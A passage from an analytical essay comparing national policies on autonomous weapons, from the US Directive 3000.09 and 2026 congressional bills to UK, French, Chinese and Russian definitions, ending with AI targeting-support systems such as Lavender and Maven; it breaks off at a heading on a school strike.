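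The drone that seeks people comes closest to what campaigners want to ban. It would need the senior reviews unless an operator selected each person or specific group, or it received a waiver. Even a sentry gun that fired at intruders under a guard's supervision would need the reviews. A non-lethal version would too, because the fourth exemption covers only materiel targets.

Reviewers might well turn the drone down. Horowitz thinks it would be much easier to prove that a weapon can recognise ships or aircraft than individual people, and harder still to prove that it can tell whether a person is a combatant. If the officials refuse approval, the directive's flow chart ends with "Do not develop or field the system". But that refusal would apply only to this drone, on the evidence at the time. The directive forbids none of the four weapons, so a later team could submit a better drone, or submit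 the same one to different officials.

### Whether the policy is unbounded

The directive is unbounded in that it prohibits no category of weapon. Horowitz says that before the 2023 rewrite, many of the Pentagon's own staff thought autonomous weapons were prohibited, while advocacy groups seemed to think the department was stockpiling killer robots. The Congressional Research Service has also corrected news reports that US policy bans autonomous weapons.

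The directive does require weapons to keep to the time and area their commander intends. The 2012 version mentioned only time. Human Rights Watch, otherwise critical, welcomed the addition of area in 2023. A weapon that cannot keep to these limits must end the attack or get further input from an operator. If a commander gives the search-box munition 30 minutes and 10 square kilometres, and it finds no radar, it may not continue into the next valley. An operator cannot give it more time without a radio link, so it has to stop.

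This rule holds a weapon to the time and area its commander intends, but the directive sets no maximum for either. A commander who intended a munition to attack any military target, anywhere, until someone recalled it would not break this rule. The senior reviewers could still refuse to approve such a weapon, and the law of war might forbid the attack.

The policy does not set an acceptable rate of error either. Designers must reduce the probability and consequences of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The 2023 text adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets". The goal of minimising failure therefore does not require officials to refuse to use a weapon altogether, whereas a prohibition would require this for the weapons it covers.

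One of the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, looks more like a fixed limit. It commits the Pentagon to having "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Read strictly, this would require an off switch on every AI weapon. Yet Horowitz says an AI-guided missile that nobody can overrule after launch is compatible with the policy. The two can be reconciled if a missile may shut itself down, or if "deactivate" can mean withdrawing the remaining missiles from service, but the directive does not specify which.

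The United States has a firmer rule for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, as Horowitz quotes it, the country commits to keeping a human "in the loop" in all cases for actions critical to the president's decisions on using them. Horowitz attributes this exception to nuclear weapons' unique destructive power. So US officials have accepted a limit that does not depend on a weapon's test results, but only for nuclear weapons and not for conventional ones.

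### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive's central standard is that weapons must be designed to let the people in charge of them apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This duty falls mainly on designers. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise, direct or operate weapons to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

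The United States deliberately left the meaning of "appropriate" open. A 2018 government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls it "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The judgment concerns how, when, where and why people use the weapon, and does not require them to control it by hand. A warship's crew might exercise this judgment by switching a gun to automatic, and a pilot might do so by launching a missile into an area where only enemy aircraft are flying.

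The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside its fighters, with human pilots overseeing their use of force. Horowitz considers a harder case, in which a later generation of these aircraft can find enemy bombers and fire missiles at them without human approval. Horowitz argues that the commander who authorised the mission has exercised human judgment and is accountable for the result, as long as tests have shown that the aircraft can identify the bombers accurately. On this account, one decision at the start of a mission can authorise several attacks, even if nobody has chosen their times and places.

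A flexible standard can govern both a naval gun that has seconds to react and an autonomous tank, for which Horowitz expects much closer oversight because ground combat is so varied. A fixed rule that a person must approve every shot could make the gun useless against a mass attack. But an outsider would find it very difficult to name a weapon or an attack that would clearly breach the flexible standard.

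Human Rights Watch complains that the directive explains neither what level of judgment is appropriate nor who decides. The complaint about who decides is only partly fair, because the three reviewing officials must verify that a weapon meets the standard, and the military services are responsible for exempt weapons. Human Rights Watch is right that the directive doesn't explain what level is appropriate, but US officials would probably not want to specify one.

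Officials have sometimes described the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this, and it never uses the phrase "in the loop", an omission Horowitz says was intentional.

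The official may have meant only that a person always authorises the mission. If so, the statement is accurate, but it would be just as accurate for the drone that seeks people. A reader of the interview could easily conclude that US policy forbids that drone.

### Testing in place of prohibition

Human Rights Watch wanted the 2023 rewrite to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, a stricter standard than the US one. The directive allows both if they pass review. The group also objected that the Pentagon had weakened its commitment on testing. In 2012, testing was supposed to "ensure" that weapons would function as anticipated, but since 2023 it has only had to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will. The new wording is more realistic, because no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in war, but it leaves officials to decide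 how much confidence is sufficient.

Some of the group's objections to the text are weaker. It feared that a new definition of "unintended engagement" would leave out indirect harm, such as damage to civilian infrastructure, but the definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage. The group also criticised the Pentagon for deleting the word "control" from a passage on failures. That passage concerned outsiders taking over a weapon, and under the 2023 text, designers must still protect weapons from interference by "unauthorized parties".

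Horowitz defends the directive by arguing that it mostly collects requirements every weapon must already meet. A weapon that could not comply with the law of war would fail its legal review, and an unreliable one should fail its tests. An accountable person authorises the use of force in each case. Horowitz also thinks AI-enabled weapons are now necessary because electronic warfare can cut the links to remotely piloted ones. If so, a ban on a whole category could prohibit weapons that would have passed every test.

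The defence is persuasive if the problem with autonomous weapons is that they make mistakes, since tests can measure mistakes and engineers can reduce them. It does not answer people who want a prohibition because they think a machine should never select a person to kill, however accurate it is.

Governing by testing also takes money and staff. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds. This office sets standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and checks whether weapons under its oversight have met them. A large cut would weaken the safeguard that supporters of the directive rely on, even if the directive's text stayed the same.

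The public has little evidence of how well the reviews work. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. So for at least its first six years, the process neither blocked nor approved anything. It may have discouraged the services from proposing weapons, but if many staff mistakenly thought such weapons were banned, that belief could have discouraged proposals as much as the rules did. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons after the 2023 update.

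The directive sets out how officials can approve offensive, fully autonomous weapons, so its text does not support Just Security's reading that the US military does not currently authorise them. Just Security adds that the Pentagon has never directly said it is not deploying such weapons, and mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, as one that could eventually produce such weapons. Congress should know more than the public does, because a law now requires the Pentagon to report to the defence committees every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, according to the Congressional Research Service.

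### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of 3 September, 90 days later, and required a review every year after that. Pentagon rules had previously called for a review of such directives at least every ten years.

The memorandum does not specify what should change. It directs security agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could refer to the senior reviews, but it also requires rigorous testing and holds commanders accountable. It does not name any weapon that the military is barred from building. It sets new rules for companies that supply AI and requires all AI that the agencies adopt to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Applied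 strictly to weapons, this requirement could go further than the 2023 directive, since nobody can correct a missile that has lost its communications link. But the department has considerable discretion in interpreting "as needed".

The 2023 directive still appeared to be the latest public version in early December 2026, three months after the deadline for revising it. The Pentagon may have issued a revision without publishing it, in which case the law requires it to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days what it changed and why.

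The department is preparing to field many more uncrewed systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach its first operational stage by October 2027 and that its mission is to build affordable uncrewed systems rapidly and at scale. Many of these systems may be unarmed or semi-autonomous. If a large share select their own targets, the same few officials will have to approve each new type twice, and the services will have more reason to ask for waivers or wider exemptions.

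A revised directive would also not cover all of the change. Under the unpublished targeting doctrine that Bloomberg described in June 2026, AI would start some steps of the targeting cycle with human supervision. Most of those steps happen in software that doesn't fire weapons, so the Pentagon could give machines more of the work that leads up to an attack without changing the 2023 directive.

### Congress and the directive

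A defence secretary can rewrite a directive without a vote, and the order to do so in 90 days worried some members of Congress. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June with six questions about the revision. He was mainly concerned about the risk to American forces and their allies. He wrote that a badly tested weapon might fire on friendly troops or on civilians near a US base abroad, and that the host country might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. He added that an enemy could trick a weapon into causing such an incident.

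People who have no moral objection to autonomous weapons can accept this practical case for strict testing. DefenseScoop obtained Gallego's letter and reported in *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* that he asked for answers by 26 June. He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS about a week after sending the letter.

Several senators want to put rules on autonomous weapons into law. The most detailed bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (Kelly, 2026), would require that a commander or operator be able to understand, supervise and stop a weapon's use of force. The Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to certify any autonomous weapon that can work without human supervision before it entered service, and independent testers would first have to try to jam, deceive and manipulate it. The bill would also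 create a central record of failures and near misses, modelled on the systems that airlines and pilots use to report safety problems.

Kelly's bill is stricter than the directive in some ways, because it makes certification a legal requirement and contains no waiver for urgent need. But it weakens its most important demands by requiring weapons to let people supervise and intervene only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". If engineers design a missile without a radio link, the bill may not require that anyone be able to stop it. The bill therefore bans no category of weapon either, and the drone that seeks people could enter service if it passed certification.

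Parts of this text went into the Senate's draft of the annual defence act, which the Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. According to Liang, most of the draft's language on autonomy follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft would write the senior review process into law. It would also require weapons to allow supervision and intervention, record how they selected targets and include fail-safes for manual control. But it also encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

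The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, as NOTUS points out, does not settle what that judgment would look like in practice. Its clearest prohibition would forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who wants rules for this technology, told NOTUS that any policy on it could be out of date within six months and must take account of what adversaries are building. That is a reason to prefer a directive that officials can revise easily. Horowitz trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing the central role of human decisions into law.

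On 5 June, the House Armed Services Committee approved a version that would require the Pentagon to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would let the department decide more of the details. In the summer of 2026, Liang judged it uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate's rules.

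## How other states define autonomy and where they set limits

The United States defines autonomous weapons broadly and forbids none of them. Several other governments have announced that they will not build "fully autonomous" weapons, which sounds much stricter. Comparing these policies requires looking at how much autonomy a weapon must have to meet each definition, what each government rules out, which steps of targeting its policy covers, and whether the policy is binding.

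### The United Kingdom

The UK used to define autonomy by whether a machine could understand a commander's intent. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) focuses instead on the human role. It calls weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" unacceptable, and says the UK has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. The new wording could apply even to a crude drone that cannot understand intent, if nobody had limited what it might attack.

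But the policy requires little human involvement. People may supervise the weapon in real time or control it by setting its "operational parameters" beforehand. The search-box munition in the earlier example would pass, because its crew chooses the type of radar, the area and the time. British officials could refuse the open-ended munition because its parameters are too loose, but the policy sets no minimum, so they could also accept it for use over an empty sea.

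The ministry allows control by preset limits because a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may need defences that open fire faster than a person can react. It also objects to ruling out ideas at the concept stage. It compares AI to electricity, which engineers make safe through design and maintenance, and warns that early "self-imposed limitations" would probably be arbitrary and soon out of date. This is an argument against red lines in general, though the ministry makes it in the same document as its promise not to build fully autonomous weapons.

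Two years later, in its *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2024), the United Kingdom urged other countries to make the same promise not to develop or deploy fully autonomous weapons. Its definition covers weapons that lack context-appropriate human involvement, and also any that operate "outside of human responsibility and accountability". But in the same submission it insisted that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, however autonomous. If that is always true in law, no weapon can be outside human accountability, and the second half of the definition describes nothing. That half makes more sense as a ban on using a weapon when nobody has been named as responsible for it, which a military could get around by naming someone.

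The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its detailed rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, a directive that staff must follow. The directive does not list forbidden systems. The ministry argues that such a list would be impossible because compliance depends on how a system works rather than what it does. It accepts that a concept might prove impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks this unlikely.

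JSP 936 requires a kind of bounded autonomy. Developers must define the conditions in which an AI component will operate, and there must be measures to "constrain or bound" its behaviour, such as limits on place, time or function. The US directive has a similar rule for weapons, but the British rule covers AI throughout the Ministry of Defence, including software that recognises objects in surveillance footage or proposes courses of action. Neither country gives figures for the limits.

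In Britain, who must approve a project depends on its ethical risk rating. The defence ministry's second most senior civil servant, or occasionally a minister, approves projects rated "severe" or "critical". Central committees handle "major" risks, and the individual services and other large branches can handle lower ones. The rating reflects the risk that remains after safeguards, so a team may not need approval at the highest level if it persuades assessors that its safeguards work. In the US, the need for senior review depends on the class of weapon, and a low risk rating would not remove it.

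The directive also allows exceptions. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may "tailor" it if they assess and manage the extra risk. A cover note describes the document as an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. The ministry must halt a system that presents unacceptable ethical risks, but only until people can manage those risks, whereas a red line would rule the system out permanently.

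These rules will soon apply to much more equipment. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (2026) reports that the government has promised a working version of the web in 2027. The 2025 defence review pledged more than £1 billion for it. The web will connect sensors, the people who decide on attacks and the weapons that carry them out. The promise about fully autonomous weapons would not restrict the web as long as people remained involved in the attacks, but JSP 936 would cover its AI. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, write that the latest investment plan gives autonomous systems more than $6.6 billion by 2030. They want mandatory testing and more openness about how the military uses AI.

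In May 2026 the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that British ministers were re-examining the rule on human involvement and that some officials wanted to make that involvement optional. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the paper that there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain needed to be able to take the human out "when required". He said this was consistent with existing policy, and pointed to British missiles that already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

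Carns was probably right about the text. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described the existing rule as requiring humans always to choose targets. The 2022 policy does not require this, because the people who set a weapon's parameters may count as sufficiently involved. Making even that involvement optional would be a much larger change, since it would allow what the government has called unacceptable.

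### NATO

NATO's principles of responsible use apply to military AI in general. The principle on responsibility, which the allies adopted in October 2021, requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care", as quoted by The Cove, and clear human responsibility for what AI does. The wording is close to that of the US and just as flexible. Another principle, governability, calls for ways to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

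NATO's definition of autonomy is much more demanding than these principles. In a passage that the UK Ministry of Defence reproduces, NATO describes a system that responds to uncertain situations by working out and choosing between "different courses of action". This is nearly the same as the Defense Science Board's 2016 definition, and NATO does not use it to ban anything.

The principles are political commitments, and each ally decides how to apply them to its own weapons. So they are compatible with both the US policy, which forbids no autonomous weapon, and the French policy, which forbids some. They also allow allies to change their policies. The Financial Times described a growing debate within NATO over whether to relax limits on autonomy because adversaries are using more autonomous drones and missiles.

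The debate became more urgent on 7 May 2026, when two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the paper that the Latvian military had discussed the possibility that jamming confused the drones, which then locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. If that is correct, reliability is the NATO principle that matters most, because the drones found the wrong facility after people had chosen a lawful kind of target.

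### France and Germany

France has renounced "fully autonomous" lethal weapons but is willing to develop "partially autonomous" ones. Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, announced the renunciation in 2019. The French Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the minister, explained the difference in an April 2021 opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons. A fully autonomous weapon could change its own operating rules beyond the framework people had set, and could attack without military commanders assessing the situation. A partially autonomous weapon may find, identify and engage targets, but it must stay within the mission that commanders gave it.

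A weapon can therefore have much more autonomy before it crosses the French line than before it crosses the US line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. France would count the search-box munition as partially autonomous, even though it selects which radar to attack. The open-ended munition would probably count as partially autonomous too, because it follows a target list it cannot change. If its software could add radio masts to that list, like the radar hunter in the earlier example, France would have a reason to forbid it.

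The French test is useful because it prevents a weapon from rewriting the limits on its own mission, and makers and inspectors can partly check this by examining what the software can change. But the test does not determine how narrow the mission must be at the start. The committee recommended that commanders limit each mission in space and time, but gave no figures. The renunciation is a ministerial policy rather than a statute, so a later government could drop it without a vote in parliament.

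German governments have also rejected fully autonomous weapons, though their definitions have varied. In 2018 German officials told the Geneva talks that a weapon had to be able to learn and develop self-awareness to count as autonomous. This test was stricter than almost any other government's, and no weapon then in service came close to meeting it. The 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are completely beyond human control and promised to work for an international ban. This definition does not require self-awareness, but the word "completely" still leaves many weapons outside the ban, because an army could argue that it keeps some control over any munition whose flight time or target list it has set.

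In a joint paper for the 2022 Geneva talks, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed a two-tier approach, which appears in UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The first tier, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, would outlaw fully autonomous weapons operating "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". Under the second, states would regulate all other lethal weapons with autonomy to ensure "appropriate human control" and human accountability.

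The first tier joins its two conditions with "and", so it may not apply to a weapon that no one can control after launch if a commander launched it under orders. Armies also have little reason to want a weapon outside their own chain of command. The second tier could have more effect because it would apply to weapons that armies do buy, but how much would depend on what "appropriate" meant for each weapon.

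### China

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) also proposes to prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest. It lists five basic characteristics of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

- Lethality: it carries a sufficiently lethal payload.
- Autonomy: people do not intervene or exercise control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
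- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China suggests that states could agree to prohibit weapons with all five characteristics, following the example of the treaty ban on blinding lasers. Reaching Critical Will also reads the list as describing weapons that have all five. If each characteristic is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and the proposed ban clearly covers only one.

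Existing weapons show how narrow this definition is. According to the Financial Times, Ukraine's Saker Scout drone uses computer vision to find and strike infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment. It is lethal and can operate with little human involvement. But it looks for particular kinds of target, so it does not kill "regardless", and a preset list is hard to reconcile with abilities that expand by themselves. A radar-hunting munition without a radio link comes closer to meeting the definition, since nobody can intervene or stop it after launch, but it also attacks only what it recognises as a radar.

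If the radar-hunting weapon could learn during flight, it would have four of the features, but the ban still wouldn't cover it because it seeks out radars rather than attacking indiscriminately. An ordinary landmine arguably has four as well, since it kills, needs no operator, cannot be recalled and explodes under anyone heavy enough to set it off, but the ban doesn't cover it because it doesn't learn.

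No publicly known weapons programme aims for all five features. A weapon that attacked regardless of its target, changed in unexpected ways and could not be stopped would endanger the army that released it. A developer who wanted something close to this could avoid the ban by removing one feature, for example by freezing the software before launch or adding a stop command that works only until the enemy jams the radio.

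Two parts of the paper could broaden the proposal. It introduces the five features with "including but not limited to", so China might agree that other weapons are unacceptable too, although the phrase could also mean that a weapon must have further features to qualify. The paper also calls for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. Such criteria would help because it is very hard to test in advance whether a machine will exceed human expectations.

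China's description of acceptable weapons is surprisingly strict. They may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them "at any time". The radar hunter without a radio link and a guided missile that nobody can recall both fail this test. Neither has all five unacceptable features, so both fall between the two categories, as do many of the weapons states disagree about. China does not propose to forbid everything outside the acceptable category, but if it did, its policy would be one of the strictest in the world.

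The paper is also unclear about how much of the targeting cycle it covers. It describes a "killing chain" of observation, orientation, decision and action, and argues that autonomy at certain links does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate. It gives reconnaissance drones as an example of autonomy outside the chain, though observation is the first link. An unarmed drone that finds a lorry and sends its position to a missile battery is, in practice, part of the attack.

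The paper does not restrict the Chinese military now. It proposes an international ban but does not promise that China will avoid the weapons it would ban in the meantime, and it lets each country choose its own measures for acceptable ones. China's *Working paper* (2025) repeats the country's support for the treaty talks in Geneva but does not commit China to any particular limit on weapons.

### Russia

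Russia defines lethal autonomous weapons narrowly and proposes no prohibition based on its definition. Its officials define such a weapon as a fully autonomous unmanned device, "other than ordnance", that carries out combat and support missions without any operator involvement. An operator who launches the device and sets its mission might count as involved, in which case very few weapons would meet the definition.

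The exception for ordnance, meaning munitions, matters even more because many of the autonomous weapons now reaching the battlefield are drones that fly into their targets and explode. A robot tank that fires shells could qualify as an autonomous weapon, but such a drone looks more like a munition. On that reading, the definition could exclude all three settings of the loitering munition in the earlier example, as well as the V2U, the Russian attack drone that can find and strike targets without an operator.

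In its 2022 paper for Geneva, also in UNIDIR's collection, Russia argues that existing international law applies to autonomous weapons. It accepts that people should keep control but wants each state to decide how. It mentions measures such as limiting the targets, area and duration of an attack, so it recognises the same operational bounds as other states without accepting any common minimum.

Cole and Wilkinson report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine caused by a weapon with no human involvement. The law on distinction and precautions would apply to the people who launched the drone however Russia classified it, but a ban that used the Russian definition might not have covered the drone.

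### India and Australia

India's defence ministry launched a framework for trustworthy military AI in October 2024. The framework evaluates systems for reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. It does not classify weapons by their degree of autonomy or list any that India will not build. Indian diplomats have opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons as premature, partly because states have not agreed on what it would regulate. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a separate Indian paper on the subject, so the government is taking part in the debate over definitions without committing to a policy on its own weapons.

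In March 2026, Australia's military required the AI systems it uses to be lawful, to follow the department's ethical principles and to have controls proportionate to their risks. The Cove reports that the policy does not turn these requirements into an operational standard for commanders, and that Australia has not chosen between the American, British and NATO formulas. In practice, Australian officers working with allies use whichever standard the ally has built into its targeting tools.

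Australia relies on a limit that someone else sets. An Australian officer using an American tool designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" must still obey Australian law, but the tool's designers may already have decided how much information appears on the screen and when the officer can intervene. If the United States loosens its policy, Australian practice could change without any decision by the Australian government.

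### The policies compared

The table describes limits that governments have set specifically for autonomy. All of these states also have duties under existing law.

| State or body | How demanding is the definition? | What is ruled out? | Which steps are covered? | Is the limit binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Fairly demanding: no context-appropriate human involvement | Fully autonomous weapons | Identifying, selecting and attacking; JSP 936 also covers targeting software | Policy that ministers can change |
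| NATO | Demanding: the system chooses its own course of action | Nothing by category | Military AI in general | Political commitment |
| France | Demanding: outside command and able to exceed its framework | Fully autonomous lethal weapons | Attacks and changes to the mission | Ministerial policy |
| Germany | Demanding: completely beyond human control | Fully autonomous lethal weapons | Use of lethal force | Political commitment |
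| China | Extremely demanding: five features together | Proposes to ban weapons with all five | The "killing chain" | No, a proposal to other states |
| Russia | Demanding: no operator involvement, and not a munition | Nothing by category | Combat and support missions | No specific limit |
| India | Military framework does not classify weapons by autonomy | Nothing by category | Military AI in general | Internal guidance |
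| Australia | No settled standard for commanders | Nothing by category | Military AI in general | Internal policy |

### Narrow bans and broad definitions

Four governments in the table renounce a category of weapon or propose to ban one, and all four define that category narrowly. Britain accepts preset parameters as a form of control, France and Germany address weapons beyond human command, and China's definition requires a weapon to have five features at once. None of these positions clearly rules out the search-box munition, which selects and attacks a target that no person has seen.

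This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because defence ministries write these definitions knowing which weapons they own and which they hope to buy. A ban on every weapon that selects its own targets would raise awkward questions about air defences and radar-hunting weapons, but ministries would give up almost nothing by banning only weapons outside all human control. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group quoted by Computer Weekly, calls the British defence ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

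A narrow definition of autonomy does not show that a government intends to prohibit anything. Russia's definition is narrow and NATO's is demanding, yet neither Russia nor NATO bans a category of weapon. India and Australia also ban none, and neither has settled on a standard. The United States fits the common claim that states with broad definitions prohibit nothing, but the other policies give that claim little support.

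Narrow bans still matter, because even a ban on a weapon nobody wants commits a government to the idea that some delegation of force is unacceptable, whatever its military value. The debate can then move on to where the line should be. Members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign made this point in Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"* (2022). They criticised the new policy for its lack of detail and leadership, but considered it significant that the government still recognised a line that machines should not cross.

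The British debate of 2026 is a modest test of this reply. Journalists and lawyers could hold ministers to the published promise, and Carns felt it necessary to say that the government would stick to its rules. But the promise was worded so loosely that he could also defend taking the human out of the loop as consistent with those rules. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing humans from targeting decisions, although doing so could put significant pressure on the law governing responsibility and the protection of civilians.

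A narrow ban can also do harm if a government uses it as a reason to refuse a wider one. The size of this risk depends mostly on the second tier, the rules for partially autonomous weapons. If France and Germany put strict limits on the area, duration and targets of these weapons, it would hardly matter that their outright ban covers so little.

New Zealand's government took a broader position in 2021, when it adopted a policy of seeking an international ban on autonomous weapons that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal or ethical requirements. Because this would cover weapons under some human control, it could include the open-ended munition and perhaps the search box in a crowded area. States could still disagree over how much predictability is enough. The policy shows that a government can write a broader ban, but New Zealand has a small military and would give up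 far less than China, Russia or the United States, so its example is little evidence of whether a major military power would accept one.

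## When software selects targets for people to approve

Most of these policies apply to the weapon that carries out the attack. But a military can let software do much of the target selection while people still order every attack. Suppose a program searches intelligence records, lists buildings to bomb, ranks them and suggests an aircraft for each. An officer looks at each entry for 20 seconds and approves it, and a pilot drops a guided bomb on the coordinates. The bomb doesn't select its target, so it is at most semi-autonomous under the US directive, and the program that wrote the list seems to fall outside the directive.

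The classification would be the same if the officer spent two hours on each building. Definitions based on the critical functions do not specify how long a person must look, what evidence must be on the screen or how many targets one officer may approve in a day. An army could therefore obey a ban on autonomous weapons while its decision-support systems did nearly all the work of selecting targets.

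### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known examples come from Israel's war in Gaza. In 2023 the magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army used a system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to find buildings that militants might be using. According to The Conversation's summary of that report, the system produced targets "almost automatically". Common Dreams reported that it identified dozens of buildings in a single day.

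*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published in the same magazine the following April, described a second system, which marks people. Lavender's developers trained it to recognise members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, using data that also included some civil defence workers, according to Fortune (2024). It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many of the learned characteristics they shared. People with high scores were listed as potential targets, and the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 names at one point. A third system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when people on the list went home, often to their families.

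According to the article quoted in Longreads (2024), officers early in the war did not have to check why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source said officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They did this knowing that the system made errors in about 10% of cases.

These figures come from six Israeli intelligence officers whom the magazine did not name, and Fortune could not verify the figures. In its reply, which The Cove quotes, the army called them "baseless in fact" and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". Nover notes in *Israel’s lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender exists. The passages that The Cove quotes do not include the army's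 own figures for review time or error rate.

Part of the disagreement is only about what to call the system. If a database ranks people and nobody has to look any further, officers can use it as a list of people to kill. The disagreement over review time matters more. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At half an hour per name, it would take 18,500 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work. So a list this long is useful in a war only if the army has many reviewers, examines a small part of the list, or reviews each name very quickly.

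If the 10% error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. This is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. The reported check could do little to correct these errors, because confirming that a target is male catches only the women whom the software marked by mistake.

The Cove, which is written for Australian officers, argues that the main problem would remain even if the figures were really 200 seconds and 1%. An army that works from lists like these needs a written procedure for how a person exercises authority over them. Israel's procedure was too weak for the pace of the war by the magazine's account and adequate by the army's, but outsiders cannot check the army's account.

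### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States has used its Maven system on a larger scale. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, made it a "program of record", which gives it a secure place in the budget. That month, US forces were using it in the war on Iran, which had begun on 28 February. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes there.

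Maven combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data in one program, where staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven can suggest targets, help staff rank them and work out the fuel and munitions for an attack, and that it cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Anthropic's language model Claude scans and summarises documents for Maven. Senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

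According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners had chosen many of the targets long before, and reviewers can work in parallel, so they could have had more than 86 seconds for each decision. To give each of 1,000 targets one fresh half-hour check within a day, a command would need about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

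There is little public evidence on Maven's accuracy. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which the system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Developers have probably improved it since then, and recognising objects in images is only one of its jobs. Still, the figures suggest that, at least in 2024, a human check made identification much more accurate if the analyst had time to look at the image properly.

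### The strike on the Minab school

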